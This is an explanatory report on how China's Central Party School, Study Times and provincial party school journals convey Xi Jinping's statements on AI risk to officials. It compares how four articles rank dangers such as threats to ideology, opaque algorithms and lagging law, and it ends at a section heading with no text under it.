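# What China's Central Party School tells officials about AI risk

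## What is the Central Party School, and how does its writing reach officials?

The Central Party School in Beijing is the Chinese Communist Party's highest school for training officials. Ministers, provincial leaders and county party secretaries study party doctrine and current policy there for a few days to several months, then return to their posts or move to higher ones. The school also publishes books, journals and a newspaper, *Study Times* (Xuexi Shibao). Some of what the party tells its officials about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) appears in these publications.

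The school trains *ganbu*, which translators render as "cadres" but which can be put more plainly as "officials". A cadre is an official or manager in the party, the state, the army or a public institution whose career the party manages, such as a mayor, a general, the head of a state-owned steel company or a university president. Being a cadre is different from being a party member, and most of the party's roughly 100 million members are not cadres.

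### The school and the schools below it

The party revised its regulations for party schools in the summer of 2025, and Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed the full text. Party schools exist at the central, provincial, city and county levels, each under the party committee of that level. Public universities must have one too. Estimates of the total run from about 2,700 to more than 3,000.

The Central Party School teaches officials at the top of the hierarchy. Officials whose appointments the central leadership controls, and those who run departments and bureaus, attend for at least two months. County party secretaries attend for at least three weeks, and younger officials on the long training course for at least four months. Seminars on a particular decision last three to five days. A batch of 531 people graduated on 5 June 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *CPC Party school holds spring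 semester graduation ceremony* (2026).

The regulations require party committees to treat an official's training record as an important basis for appointment and promotion, so students have reason to pay attention. They mostly study doctrine. In schools at city level and above, party theory and "party spirit" (loyalty, discipline and the party's history) must fill at least 70% of class hours each term. The remaining hours cover everything else, including job skills such as preventing and defusing risks. A lecture on Xi Jinping's remarks about AI could presumably count towards the 70%, but one on how AI systems fail would have to fit into the remaining hours.

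Each party committee runs its own school, so the Central Party School does not own the provincial ones. Higher schools "guide" lower ones on courses, textbooks and research, sometimes in detail. *关于申报2020年度全国地方党校（行政学院）重点调研课题的通知* (2020), the Central Party School's call for research proposals from local party schools, came with a list of permitted topics and a warning not to submit anything outside it. Each provincial school could send up to six proposals, at least one institutional entry had to concern Xi Jinping's political thought, and the Central Party School chose the winners after anonymous review.

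Speeches reach officials by the same route. Xinhua's *中央党校（国家行政学院）举行秋季学期开学典礼 蔡奇出席并讲话* (2026) reports that on 29 August 2026 the school's president told new students that studying Xi's thought on party building was an important political task for the whole party. Three days later, the head of personnel for the Beijing party committee gave students at the city's party school the same task in nearly the same words, according to Qianlong's *北京市委党校举行秋季学期开学典礼* (2026). Neither report mentions AI.

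Three national academies operate alongside this hierarchy, in Pudong (Shanghai) and the old revolutionary bases of Jinggangshan and Yan'an. They are called executive leadership academies in English, and the president of the Central Party School also heads them. Their students watched the August ceremony by video link.

### Who leads it

For thirty years the party has reserved the school's presidency for its next leader or a chief ideologue, according to *Why the new party academy role held by Xi Jinping's chief of staff* (2026), a South China Morning Post explainer in The Star. Hu Jintao held the post from 1993 to 2002, and his successor as party leader, Xi Jinping, held it from 2007 to 2012, while he was heir apparent. Chen Xi, a former classmate of Xi Jinping who had been the party's personnel chief, led the school from 2017.

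Cai Qi replaced Chen in June 2026. Cai ranks fifth in the party and directs its General Office, which in effect makes him Xi's chief of staff. State media first called him president of the school in their report of the graduation on 5 June. On 18 June the human resources ministry announced that he had also taken over from Chen as president of the National Academy of Governance, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China's Cai Qi cements spot as Xi confidant*. The academy and the school have been one institution with two names since 2018.

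A school so close to the leader's office should not be expected to comment independently. In *习近平在全国党校工作会议上的讲话*, his speech to a national conference on party schools in 2015, Xi argued that party schools must bear the party's surname, meaning that they must belong to the party, because they are the main channel for training leading officials. The current regulations oblige teachers to keep in step with the central leadership in thought, politics and action.

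The same regulations also make the schools a think tank. China Daily's *Xi urges Party schools to play better role in cultivating talent* (2025) reported that Xi again asked them for advice in September 2025. A professor who writes about AI may therefore be writing for Party leaders as well as for students.

### The channels

*Study Times* is the most visible of them. The school founded it in September 1999, and it comes out on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Its 2016 masthead listed its main readers as intellectuals and party and government officials at all levels, and called it the party's only openly circulated newspaper devoted to study. In its *Original Source*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that translates Chinese policy texts, credits the paper with authoritative analysis of party directives.

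Many Study Times authors do not work at the school. CSIS identifies three contributors, a small sample but a varied one: a leading party theorist, a research fellow at a prominent think tank, and the head of the commission that oversees state-owned enterprises. In June 2016 the paper also reprinted part of a book on Xi edited by a scholar in the United States. The excerpt, *传统文化是独特战略资源* ("Traditional culture is a unique strategic resource"; Hsiung, 2016), praised Xi's Confucian temperament. Readers can therefore conclude very little from an article's appearance in Study Times unless they know who wrote it.

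Tolerance for outside authors has limits, which also apply to staff, even when they write for other publications. Deng Yuwen, an editor at *Study Times*, lost his post in 2013 after arguing in the *Financial Times* that China should abandon North Korea.

The school's journals have a narrower readership. The main academic one is the *Journal of the Party School of the Central Committee of the C.P.C*, which began publication in 1997, according to the catalogue of Oriprobe, a vendor. The school also has a magazine for serving officials, *Chinese Cadres Tribune*, and its own press for books and textbooks. Provincial party schools publish academic journals too. Teachers at provincial schools and doctoral students have a better chance of appearing in those journals than in the capital's newspaper, so the articles deserve less weight.

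Serving leaders must give at least 20% of the lectures in the main courses, so officials hear from their superiors as well as from teachers and each other. When the most senior leaders speak, the lecture is also a policy event. Xi opened a session for the principal officials of the provinces and ministries at the school in January 2026 with a speech, and Cai closed it by stressing the speech's importance, according to People's Daily Online's *Officials urged to ensure sound start for 15th Five-Year Plan period* (2026). Course topics also follow the leadership's concerns. The school recently added rare earths and supply-chain security, according to The Star.

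The last channel is assigned reading, which reaches officials outside the classroom. Party committees in ministries, companies and universities send the units under them lists of texts to read, often with the texts attached. Each unit's leaders study the texts as a group, and party branches study them at their meetings. Most of these texts come from the leadership or state media, and the Central Party School may have had no part in them.

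### Three terms that translation blurs

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" (the absence of accidents) and "security" (protection from enemies), so translators must choose between them. A reading pack that Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) compiled for its staff and students in May 2025 uses the word in several senses. It refers to safety at work in one speech by Xi, the security of the food supply in another, and national security in the report of a conference on China's neighbours. The pack also contains the demand that AI be *anquan*, reliable and controllable. The grammar doesn't show whether the danger is a faulty system, a foreign attacker or a politically unwelcome answer, and an official could reasonably think of all three.

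Xi introduced the comprehensive national security concept in 2014. It extends national security from politics and defence to fields such as the economy, culture, data and technology. Political security, meaning above all the party's hold on power, comes first. AI problems as different as a leak of personal data, a shortage of foreign chips and a chatbot that contradicts the party on history therefore all count as national security problems, and officials who have learned the doctrine will look for them as such.

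The formula "coordinating development and security" means that officials must pursue growth and security together. Cai used it in August 2026 about the economy. Xi applied it to generative AI in an October 2024 speech on culture that the Beijing pack reprints. The formula doesn't specify how much growth to give up for how much safety, which regulators have to decide.

### Which texts commit the party

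The order below is inferred from who speaks in each kind of text and who has to approve it, because the regulations for party schools do not rank texts by authority.

| Kind of text | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech, or the official summary of one | The direction all party bodies must follow | Details, deadlines, and anything cut from the published version |
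| Official study guide, which explains a party decision point by point | How officials are to understand the decision | New policy, since a guide only explains |
| Signed article by a serving official | Usually the line of the author's own department | The positions of other departments |
| Professor's essay | That an editor found the view fit to print | Whether any leader shares it |
| Doctoral student's paper | That the subject is open to academic work | Almost everything else |

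Who wrote an article matters more than where it appeared. A minister and a professor may both write in the same issue of *Study Times*, but only the minister has a department that will act on the article. The weight of articles signed by the paper's editorial department is harder to judge. They carry more weight than a professor's essay because they are published on behalf of an institution, but they are still commentary and cannot decide policy.

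An essay's authority is hardest to judge when it quotes Xi. Nearly every author on AI does so, but only the quoted sentence has the full authority of the top row. If an essay moves from Xi's general call for risk warnings to a particular danger from advanced AI, the professor has added that danger, however smoothly it follows.

### One text on its way down

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the party's leading body of some two dozen people, held a collective study session on AI. At these sessions, members hear a lecture by an expert and then a speech by Xi. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the lecture on AI. Xinhua, the state news agency, publishes a summary of each session. Its summary of the April session is mostly about developing AI and has one paragraph on the risks.

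Five days later, the propaganda department of Beijing Institute of Technology sent the university's party organisations their reading list for May. Xinhua's summary was third of twelve required items. The first covered Xi's visit to a Shanghai centre for AI start-ups. Three essays on AI were optional, including one by the computer scientist Gao Wen on seizing the historic opportunity. The required texts came in a booklet that reproduced the summary without notes or questions.

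A vocational rail transport college in Hebei province circulated the same text that month. Its bulletin, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调 坚持自立自强 突出应用导向 推动人工智能健康有序发展* (河北轨道运输职业技术学院, 2025), is three pages long and contains only the summary, in the same wording as the Beijing version. It was the college's thirty-ninth bulletin of the year, a rate of about two a week, so staff had many other party texts to read.

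The university then passed the summary down to its school of computer science, which put it third in the June pack for the leaders' study group (Beijing Institute of Technology, *2025 年理论中心组学习材料*, 2025). These three documents, from two colleges, prove only distribution. They do not record whether anyone discussed the paragraph on risk or read that far. University staff and students are also a wider audience than the officials party schools train.

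The university also circulated a *Study Times* article on the conduct of party members, written by the newspaper's editorial department. The article was in a further set of readings issued on 23 May. Beijing Institute of Technology's *关于发布《师生理论学习指南》“深入贯彻中央八项规定精神学习教育”专题学习材料（第 3期）的通知* (2025) suggested using these readings in study groups of the faculties' party committees, in branch meetings, and in the half-day a month that teachers spend on theory. The computer scientists reprinted the article in June in the same pack as the AI summary.

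## How do these texts use Xi Jinping's statements on AI?

Authors who write about AI for Chinese officials have fairly few sentences by Xi to quote, and most of them concern growth. The table lists the main statements that mention risk. Xi made some of these to officials and others to foreign governments, and his wording changes with the audience.

| Date and occasion | Words on risk | Share of the text |
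|---|---|---|
| September 2018, letter to the World AI Conference in Shanghai | AI raises new issues in law, security, employment, ethics and government | One sentence |
| 31 October 2018, Politburo study session | Officials must assess and prevent potential risks and keep AI safe, reliable and controllable | About two sentences |
| 30 May 2023, National Security Commission | The party must improve the security governance of online data and AI | One clause |
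| 18 October 2023, Global AI Governance Initiative | AI must always remain under human control; governments should test systems and grade them by risk | Several of its points |
| 25 April 2025, Politburo study session | AI brings unprecedented risks; China needs laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response | One paragraph of eight, about a tenth of the characters |
| 20 January 2026, speech to provincial and ministerial leaders | AI brings some latent dangers | Part of one sentence |
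| 17 July 2026, speech to the World AI Conference | AI brings inherent and secondary risks; governments must prevent misuse and loss of control and keep AI under human control | One of four main points, plus two shorter passages |
| 19 November 2026, meeting with Donald Trump | China and the United States should guard against AI security risks and keep AI under human control | One sentence |

At the 2018 session, Xi already used the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable". He also called AI a strategic lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition. When Xinhua and the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News looked back at the session in July 2026, both quoted the lines about competition but not the one about risk.

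The two statements from 2023 are very different. The National Security Commission, a party body that Xi chairs, covered AI in one item of a long list. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced to foreign leaders in Beijing, is a diplomatic document and the earliest text in the table with the demand for human control. In July 2024, the party's Third Plenum also called for oversight of AI safety, but in a Central Committee decision rather than a speech by Xi.

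### The speech at the Central Party School

On 20 January 2026, Xi spoke at the Central Party School to the heads of provinces, ministries and other institutions, who had come to study the party's proposals for the next five-year plan. The summary that Xinhua published the same day lists "a new round of technological revolution and industrial transformation" among the changes that officials should watch, without elaborating or naming AI. The state broadcaster, CCTV, used the same wording on the evening news (*Xi Jinping Delivered an Important Speech at the Opening Ceremony*, 2026), and People's Daily (2026) carried the summary on its front page the next morning.

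Xi's remarks on AI became public a hundred days later, when *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal, printed the speech itself. Xi gave two examples of changing conditions, first AI and then the shrinking population. He said AI was creating new ways to produce, live, study and work and had helped development in many areas, but had also brought "some latent dangers". Officials therefore had to get better at both seizing opportunities and avoiding risks, he said. His word for the dangers, *yinhuan*, is the one safety inspectors use for hidden hazards such as faulty wiring. Later in the speech, he used the same word for what officials leave behind when they build vanity projects.

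This is milder than the reference to "unprecedented" risks nine months earlier, and Xi did not specify the dangers. Authors who had not attended the speech could not quote its remarks on AI until the end of April.

### The fuller wording of July 2026

Xi went into more detail in front of foreign guests. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026) is the official English version of his speech to the World AI Conference. Risk is the second of its four points, after one on openness and innovation. Xi repeated his April 2025 demands for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and added demands to prevent misuse and ensure human control. He ended the point by complaining about countries that overstretch the concept of national security, apparently a reference to American export controls.

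Near the end of the Chinese text, which Xinhua printed in full, Xi added that the faster AI advances, the more promptly measures against loss of control must improve. His term for loss of control, *shikong*, is also the usual Chinese term for AI that its operators can no longer correct or stop.

The Chinese and English versions of Xi's remarks describe China's record differently. In the Chinese version, Xi said that China gives equal weight to development and security. The English version has China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" and omits the equal weight given to development. It also changes the older phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" to "safe, secure and controllable".

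Moneycontrol's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump at the White House in September that the two largest AI powers are responsible for keeping the technology under human control. This is a weak source for a Chinese leader's words, because it is a Hindi report from an Indian financial news site. The November statement is better sourced, because Xinhua published it in the official account of Xi and Trump's meeting in Shenzhen. Xi had opened the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city a day earlier, and his remarks quoted in AFP's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* present AI as an area for cooperation and a source of growth.

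In the statements listed here, Xi demands human control of AI only when he addresses foreigners. When he addresses officials, he speaks of "controllable" AI or of latent dangers. Eight texts are too few to establish a rule, and officials can also read the diplomatic texts because Chinese media reprint them. Still, an author writing about AI escaping control will find more supporting quotations in Xi's diplomatic statements than in his instructions to the party.

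### The April 2025 summary, passage by passage

The summary of the April 2025 Politburo session is the fullest of the domestic statements. It runs to about 1,000 Chinese characters, of which roughly 110 concern risk. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* prints the summary in Chinese and English side by side.

The main instruction, in the first paragraph, is that China must rely on itself, put applications first and use its "new whole-nation system", in which the state provides organisation and resources while much of the innovation comes from the market. Safety is one of three adjectives in Xi's call for AI to develop in a beneficial, safe and fair direction.

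In the summary, Xi calls AI a strategic technology and praises China's progress, then admits weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also translated the summary, as Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), but its version lacks this admission. English readers who use it may miss the worry behind the paragraph that follows.

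That paragraph is about self-reliance. Xi wants researchers to strengthen basic theory and master high-end chips and basic software, so that China's AI hardware and software are *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable". "Controllable" here means that China does not depend on foreign suppliers. The same word also appears in the passage on risk, where its meaning is less clear.

Xi then turns to application. China has plenty of data, a complete range of industries and a huge market, and he wants companies to lead universities and research institutes in putting AI to use. He also asks for more computing infrastructure and wider sharing of data. In the paragraph on talent, he first calls for intellectual property rules, taxes, government procurement and access to facilities to support AI. He also wants schools at every level to teach it, and researchers to get better career support and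 fairer evaluation.

Xi turns to risk only after this, in two sentences. In the first, he says AI brings unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks and challenges, naming the opportunities first. In the second, he tells officials to move quickly on laws, policies, rules for use and ethical standards, and to build a system for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Officials would recognise that sequence from floods and industrial accidents. The second sentence ends with "safe, reliable and controllable", and the summary closes with a paragraph on international cooperation and help for poorer countries.

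In *Forum*, a collection of comments that Stanford University's DigiChina project published days after the session, Webster, Loke and other specialists disagreed about how much of this was new. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment considered it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of safety concerns so far. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, noted that Chinese leaders had never before called AI risks unprecedented, and that documents at this level usually contain only a sentence or two on safety. They also found forerunners of the monitoring and response system in 2021 ethics guidelines and in the February 2025 revision of the national emergency plan.

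Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since 2018. The summary does not mention generative AI, large language models or any other developments since then, and the lecturer was an older machine learning researcher who specialised in computer vision. Toner and Singer could both be right, since Xi used stronger words about risk without being more specific.

Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the session had discussed the most advanced risks. The published text doesn't show whether it did. It gives no example of a harm, assigns no task to a department and sets no deadline. Because the text is so general, writers can easily quote its sentence on unprecedented risks in articles about forged videos, unemployment or machines escaping human control.

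### How Zhang Donggang builds on a quotation

Articles of this type conventionally open with a quotation from Xi, explain what it requires, divide the requirement into tasks under parallel headings, and end with a call for party leadership. Xi's own speeches have much the same structure. In January he told officials to understand the plenum's decision "comprehensively, deeply and accurately", explained each adverb, made four points about the decision and finished with the party's ability to lead the economy. Premier Li Qiang, who chaired the session, then asked everyone to align their thoughts and actions with the speech, according to Xinhua.

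On 25 May 2026, *Study Times* printed an article of this type on its front page, *Constructing China's Autonomous Knowledge System in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang Donggang is party secretary of Renmin University in Beijing, which is known for the social sciences. He begins with the rise of generative AI and then quotes Xi calling philosophy and the social sciences important instruments for understanding and transforming the world. The quotation isn't about AI and comes from a speech Xi gave in 2016, years before ChatGPT.

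Zhang moves from the quotation to his own thesis in two sentences. In the first, he claims that AI reaches into the deep structure of scholarship when it combines with the social sciences. The second begins "This requires us to grasp deeply" and presents his thesis that AI and the social sciences shape each other, with AI giving scholars new energy and scholars guiding the healthy development of AI. Grammatically, "this" refers to Zhang's claim, but because the claim comes straight after the quotation, a hurried reader could easily think that Xi had set the requirement.

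Zhang does not mention Xi when analyzing three changes that AI brings to scholarship. Research methods change because scholars can study data trails and simulate societies. The production of knowledge changes because software can search the literature and suggest topics. The evaluation of scholars changes because algorithms can check papers and measure their influence.

Zhang begins the next part with three dangers. Scholars may depend too much on algorithms, abuse of AI-generated text may erode originality, and those with better access to the technology may pull further ahead of the rest. He concludes that AI must serve the core goal of an autonomous knowledge system, and that its use must proceed "steadily, securely and under control". The last words echo the official formula, but Zhang cites nothing by Xi for any of the three dangers, all of which concern academic life. He then returns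 to his main subject and sets out what such a knowledge system needs, including its own signature concepts.

The most important borrowing from Xi is the phrase "autonomous knowledge system", which appears without quotation marks. Xi used it when he visited Renmin University in April 2022, and it means a body of Chinese social science that doesn't depend on Western concepts. Most officials who read *Study Times* would recognize it. The phrase also suits the author, who heads a university for the social sciences and so has good reason to argue that AI needs guidance from those fields.

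### What selection does

Gao Wen's essay *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the *People's Daily* on 24 February 2025, offers a comparison from outside the school. Gao directs Pengcheng Laboratory, which is subject to American export restrictions, and Beijing Institute of Technology later gave the essay to its staff as optional reading. It opens with two lines from Xi's remarks at the 2018 session. In one, Xi compares AI to the lead goose of a flock because it pulls other industries along. In the other, he says that AI will decide whether China can seize the opportunities of a new industrial revolution. The essay appeared before the April 2025 session, but Gao could have opened with Xi's 2018 line on potential risks and did not.

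A few lines later, Gao calls AI a strategic lever for winning the initiative in technological competition and a strategic resource for raising the country's productive forces. In Chinese, the sentence is almost word for word the one United Daily News quotes from Xi's 2018 remarks, but Gao prints it without quotation marks, as part of his own argument.

Two official compilations, neither from the Central Party School, differ just as much in what they select from the April 2025 summary. Xinhua published a study note on Xi's guidance of AI three days before the World AI Conference opened. Dangjian.cn, a website run by the party's Propaganda Department, published a list of his remarks on AI five days after the opening.

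| Passage in the April 2025 summary | Xinhua, 14 July 2026 | Dangjian.cn, 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic theory, chips and software | Quoted | Left out |
| Innovation led by companies | Quoted | Quoted at length |
| AI education and talent | Quoted | Left out |
| Unprecedented opportunities and risks | Repeated without quotation marks | Quoted |
| Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Left out | Quoted |

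In the study note, Xinhua's reporters use the sentence on unprecedented risks to move from industry to Xi's 2018 letter, and then to international cooperation and help for developing countries. In the original, measures against those risks follow the sentence. Someone who knew the April session only from this note would learn that AI is risky and that China is generous about sharing it, but not that Xi had ordered officials to build a warning system.

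Dangjian.cn followed the four points of Xi's July speech and paired each with an older quotation. Under risk, it reprinted the full April paragraph and the July passage on human control. This brought Xi's demand for human control, originally made to an international audience, to party members. Dangjian.cn left out his closing sentence on loss of control. His 2024 remark that generative AI calls for coordinating development and security appears under culture, the context in which he originally made it, so readers looking for AI risk could miss it.

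In the version of his January speech printed in *Qiushi*, Xi warned officials not to take the plenum's decision out of context. The official summary includes his request to treat the decision as a whole but omits this warning.

### Do the quotations carry the argument?

Zhang's account of how AI changes research would read the same without its opening quotation from Xi. So would his warnings about originality and unequal access, which rest on his knowledge of universities. This suggests that the quotation only authorises the article, by showing that a party secretary is writing within the party line. It would do the same for an essay on almost any other topic in the social sciences.

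Zhang takes from Xi the idea that China should have an autonomous knowledge system, and does not argue for it. He then judges AI by whether it helps or hinders that goal, so the rest of his argument would lose its point for readers who rejected Xi's premise. Gao relies on Xi even more. His claim that AI is decisive for national strength is Xi's own, and his examples from hospitals, schools and traffic management illustrate the claim but do not test it.

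Xi's statements are therefore more useful to these authors for setting an aim than for discussing danger. The April 2025 paragraph offers little support for an argument about any particular risk, because Xi named none. An author who believes that officials should prepare for loss of control can now quote the party's leader, from his July 2026 speech, on the need for precautions, and an editor would find it difficult to cut that quotation. The author would still have to explain how control might be lost, since Xi did not.

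## Which AI risks do Study Times and the party school journals put first?

This section compares four articles published between January 2024 and May 2026, two in *Study Times* and two in provincial party school journals. Three were already known by title and the fourth came from a web search, so they are not a systematic sample. *Study Times* alone publishes about 150 issues a year, and none of the four articles comes from the Central Party School's own journals. The articles can show how authors argue but not how often a risk is discussed, and other articles may often discuss a risk that these four omit.

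The oldest of the four articles is Li Chunyan's, in *Study Times*, about AI and China's image abroad. Jane Cai reported on it for the South China Morning Post in *Beijing must harness AI to boost China’s image on the ‘global stage’*. A year later, Wang Zengjie and Yuan Jianwei (2025) discussed AI and ideology in *The Risks and Their Defusing Paths in the Mainstream Ideological Dissemination*, published in the Guangdong party school's *Lingnan Journal*. Wang Yukai (2026) surveyed the problems that all governments share in *Common Issues and Response Strategies in Global AI Governance*. The fourth article is Zhang's essay on AI and scholarship. This section relies on abstracts for the two journal articles and on Cai's report for Li Chunyan's argument.

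For comparison, the table includes an essay from outside the party school publications, Li Shenglong's *Building an Artificial Intelligence Governance System with Chinese Characteristics* (2025). Li is a professor of economics at the Central Party School, but he published the essay in *Hongqi Wengao* (Red Flag Manuscripts), a party theory journal.

| Date | Author and post | Publication | Risks, in the author's order | Remedy |
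|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Li Chunyan, post not known | *Study Times* | Flawed values in AI-generated content | Stronger review of content; better use of the technology |
| 2025, no. 1 | Wang Zengjie and Yuan Jianwei, Henan party school | *Lingnan Journal* (Guangdong party school) | The party's message loses its voice, accuracy, standing, credibility and effect | Party leadership, core socialist values, command of the technology, supply-side reform, laws |
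| 2026, no. 2 | Wang Yukai, Central Party School | Journal of the Tianjin party school | Lagging governance, algorithmic black boxes, incomplete laws, poor coordination, rivalry over international rules, digital divide | Central planning, rules and standards, technical coordination, wider access |
| 25 May 2026 | Zhang, party secretary of Renmin University | *Study Times* | Dependence on algorithms, loss of originality, unequal access | AI that serves an autonomous knowledge system |
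| 2025, no. 12 (comparison) | Li Shenglong, Central Party School | *Hongqi Wengao* | Opaque algorithms, discrimination, privacy leaks, unclear liability, lagging law | Central planning, ethics reviews, laws, cooperation with companies and the public, domestic technology, international rules |

### Ideology and public opinion

Wang Zengjie and Yuan Jianwei examine how AI affects the spread of "mainstream ideology", which in Chinese official writing means the party's own doctrine, whether or not most people believe it. They work at the Henan party school's branch for provincial government and party offices, so their usual students are provincial officials.

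They trace the link between AI and ideology to cognitive science, the study of how minds perceive, learn and reason. Presumably they mean that a technology built on theories of thinking will affect what people think. This is a loose argument, because a recommendation algorithm influences opinion through what it displays, whatever theory its designers started from. They also describe AI as both innovative and destructive. It spreads the party's message faster, but it could also make the message fail in five ways.

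The Chinese names of the five failures all begin with *shi*, "to lose". The abstract lists the failures but doesn't explain how each one happens, so the examples in the last column are guesses based on the names.

| Term | Literal meaning | English in the journal | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| *shisheng* | Losing one's voice | Loss of voice | A video app fills people's screens with entertainment, and party content never reaches them |
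| *shizhen* | Losing accuracy | Distortion | A chatbot garbles a point of doctrine |
| *shiluo* | Being lost or neglected | Loss | Other ideas crowd out the doctrine and it loses its standing |
| *shixin* | Losing trust | Dishonesty | People who have seen many forged videos stop believing official ones |
| *shixiao* | Losing effect | Failure | People receive the message but it does not persuade them |

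*Shixin* can be translated as "dishonesty", but "loss of credibility" fits better beside the other four terms. In this order, the failures could form a chain in which people first do not hear the message, then hear it wrongly, and finally ignore it. The party is the victim in every case, so a pensioner who loses her savings to a forged video call would count only if she trusted official information less afterwards. *Shikong*, loss of control, begins with the same *shi* but is not one of the five.

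The paper lists four traits of these risks. They are hard to notice, hard to contain once they spread, too complex to identify easily, and unpredictable in how they change. An official might recognise this description from epidemics or financial panics. It also justifies a lot of supervision, since officials can never be sure that there is no hidden risk.

The proposed remedy is an "intelligent defence line" with five parts. Party leadership is the foundation, and the core socialist values, the party's official list of twelve virtues, are the guide. Innovation in the technology and command of it come next. "Command" here means that the party directs the technology, not that engineers can switch off a faulty system. The next part is "supply-side reform", an economic slogan about improving what factories produce. Applied to ideology, it probably means producing propaganda that people would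 want to read. Laws and regulations come last.

These remedies suit some of the traits better than others. If the risks are as unpredictable as the authors claim, rules written in advance won't cover many of them. Better content could help even against threats no one has identified, but it would have to compete for attention on platforms whose algorithms the authors distrust. In the abstract, the authors call one of the five parts the foundation and another the focus, but don't otherwise rank them.

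The article about propaganda cites the Third Plenum of 2024 for the principle of using institutions to prevent and defuse risks. That principle applies to any risk. Li Shenglong's essay about regulation cites the same plenum for its specific call to set up a system for regulating AI security. The plenum therefore supports both pieces, much as Xi's general sentences on risk do.

The article probably wasn't widely read. The catalogue that lists it gives *Lingnan Journal* an impact factor of 0.229, or roughly one citation a year for every four recent articles. Officials may read journals that academics do not cite, but nothing suggests that this article reached many of them.

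### China's voice abroad

Li Chunyan wrote instead about foreigners who learn about China from AI-generated text. According to Jane Cai, Li expected such content to bring "profound changes" to international communication. Li argued that as AI-generated content gains influence over public opinion, countries that understand tools such as OpenAI's ChatGPT gain a larger say in how people discuss world affairs. Li concluded that China should learn to use these tools and that its propaganda officials should pay more attention to what the tools produce.

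Chinese writers call this influence *huayuquan*, translated as "discourse right" or "discourse power". It means the ability to make others listen and to set the terms of a debate. Li believed AI mattered for both discourse power and China's overall strength, so a country that ignored the technology would leave the debate to others.

Li warned that AI-generated text had "value defects" and said Chinese media should make up for them by checking content more strictly. Jane Cai does not give an example, but a plausible one is a chatbot that learned mostly from English-language sources and repeats their views on Tibet or Taiwan. A Chinese editor who used it to write for foreigners could spread those views in China's name.

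Li was probably asking officials to censor AI-generated content with greater care. Jane Cai writes that Li asked them to be "more cautious about censoring" it, which sounds like a call to censor less, but her opening sentence and the subheading both describe a call for stronger scrutiny. The article is therefore poor evidence of a liberal view in *Study Times*.

Jane Cai compares the article with Xi's instructions to the Politburo in 2019. Xi wanted the media to use AI to gather, produce and distribute news and to collect feedback, and wanted the party's mainstream values to steer algorithms. Li applied much the same approach to a newer technology and a foreign audience. Both wanted the party to adopt the tool and supervise its output.

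The article is also dated. In January 2024, the best-known chatbot was American, so Li used it as the main example. Eighteen months later, Li Shenglong could cite the rapid rise of DeepSeek and other Chinese models, which he credited with improving city government, public services and energy management. An author writing now about China's voice abroad could ask what foreigners learn from Chinese chatbots as well as American ones.

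For two professors, Wang Yukai and Li Shenglong, a weak Chinese voice on international rules would mean following standards that other countries wrote. Wang lists fierce competition over these rules fifth among his six challenges, and he presents China as a country that helps to build a fair and open system. Li expects better regulation at home to give China more influence over AI governance abroad.

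### Slow governments and opaque algorithms

Wang Yukai's article has the longest list of dangers of the four. Wang has unusually good access to government for a professor. Besides holding a post at the Central Party School, he served two terms on an expert committee that advises the state on the spread of information technology. The National Social Science Fund, which distributes state research money, funded the article as part of a project on how China leads and manages the internet.

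The first challenge Wang lists is the gap between fast-moving technology and slow governance. He then lists algorithmic black boxes, imperfect legal systems, poor coordination among the parties involved, the competition over rules and a widening digital divide. Only the black boxes are a property of the technology. Slow governance, imperfect law and poor coordination are faults in how governments and others respond to it. The list doesn't include any specific harm that AI might cause.

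Li Shenglong names four problems that arise as engineers design algorithms, train them on data and put their decisions into effect: opacity, discrimination, leaks of private information and unclear liability. He argues that without supervision, an algorithm may preserve or amplify society's existing biases. A model trained on past hiring decisions, for example, can learn the prejudices of the people who made them.

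Opacity makes the other problems harder to correct. Large models reach their results through billions of numerical settings, and even their developers often cannot explain a particular answer. Li argues that it is hard to say who is responsible for errors in automated decisions, and that this adds to public worry about AI. To give an example that is not Li's, if hospital software misses a tumour, the hospital can blame the developer, the developer can blame the data, and the patient cannot show which of them made the mistake.

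Li calls the gap between technology and law more severe than any of these problems. He argues that AI changes too fast for the traditional way of governing technology, so laws, ethical principles and institutions repeatedly fall behind and cannot restrain it. He also admits that China still has lagging laws, unsuitable regulatory methods and divided responsibilities. This criticizes the government, although Li names no department and his next sentence calls for more central planning.

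Both professors thus consider slow government a leading danger of AI. Their profession may explain some of this. Wang specialises in administration and writes for officials, who can do more about a missing regulation than about the inner workings of a neural network. Xi's April 2025 instruction to move quickly on laws and policies also makes it safer for an author to complain that the laws are late. Li quotes the instruction in full at the start of his section on remedies.

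Both men also begin their remedies with "top-level design", the party's term for planning in which the central leadership sets the structure and lower levels fill it in. Li wants platforms for regulating AI security, regular guidelines on preventing risks, and a body or mechanism to coordinate departments. He also mentions, in one sentence, three technical methods: value alignment (training a model to act on chosen values), red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and testing. He does not explain how an official should use the results.

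Li's legal proposals are more specific. He wants special legislation on transparency, explanations and liability, strict rules for data that crosses borders or passes between several users, and standards for each industry. He says companies and research institutes should set up independent ethics bodies and disclose ethical problems during development. He also asks regulators to be open, tolerant and quick to adapt, but does not discuss what should happen if regulators and these ethics bodies disagree.

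### Data leaks and foreign dependence

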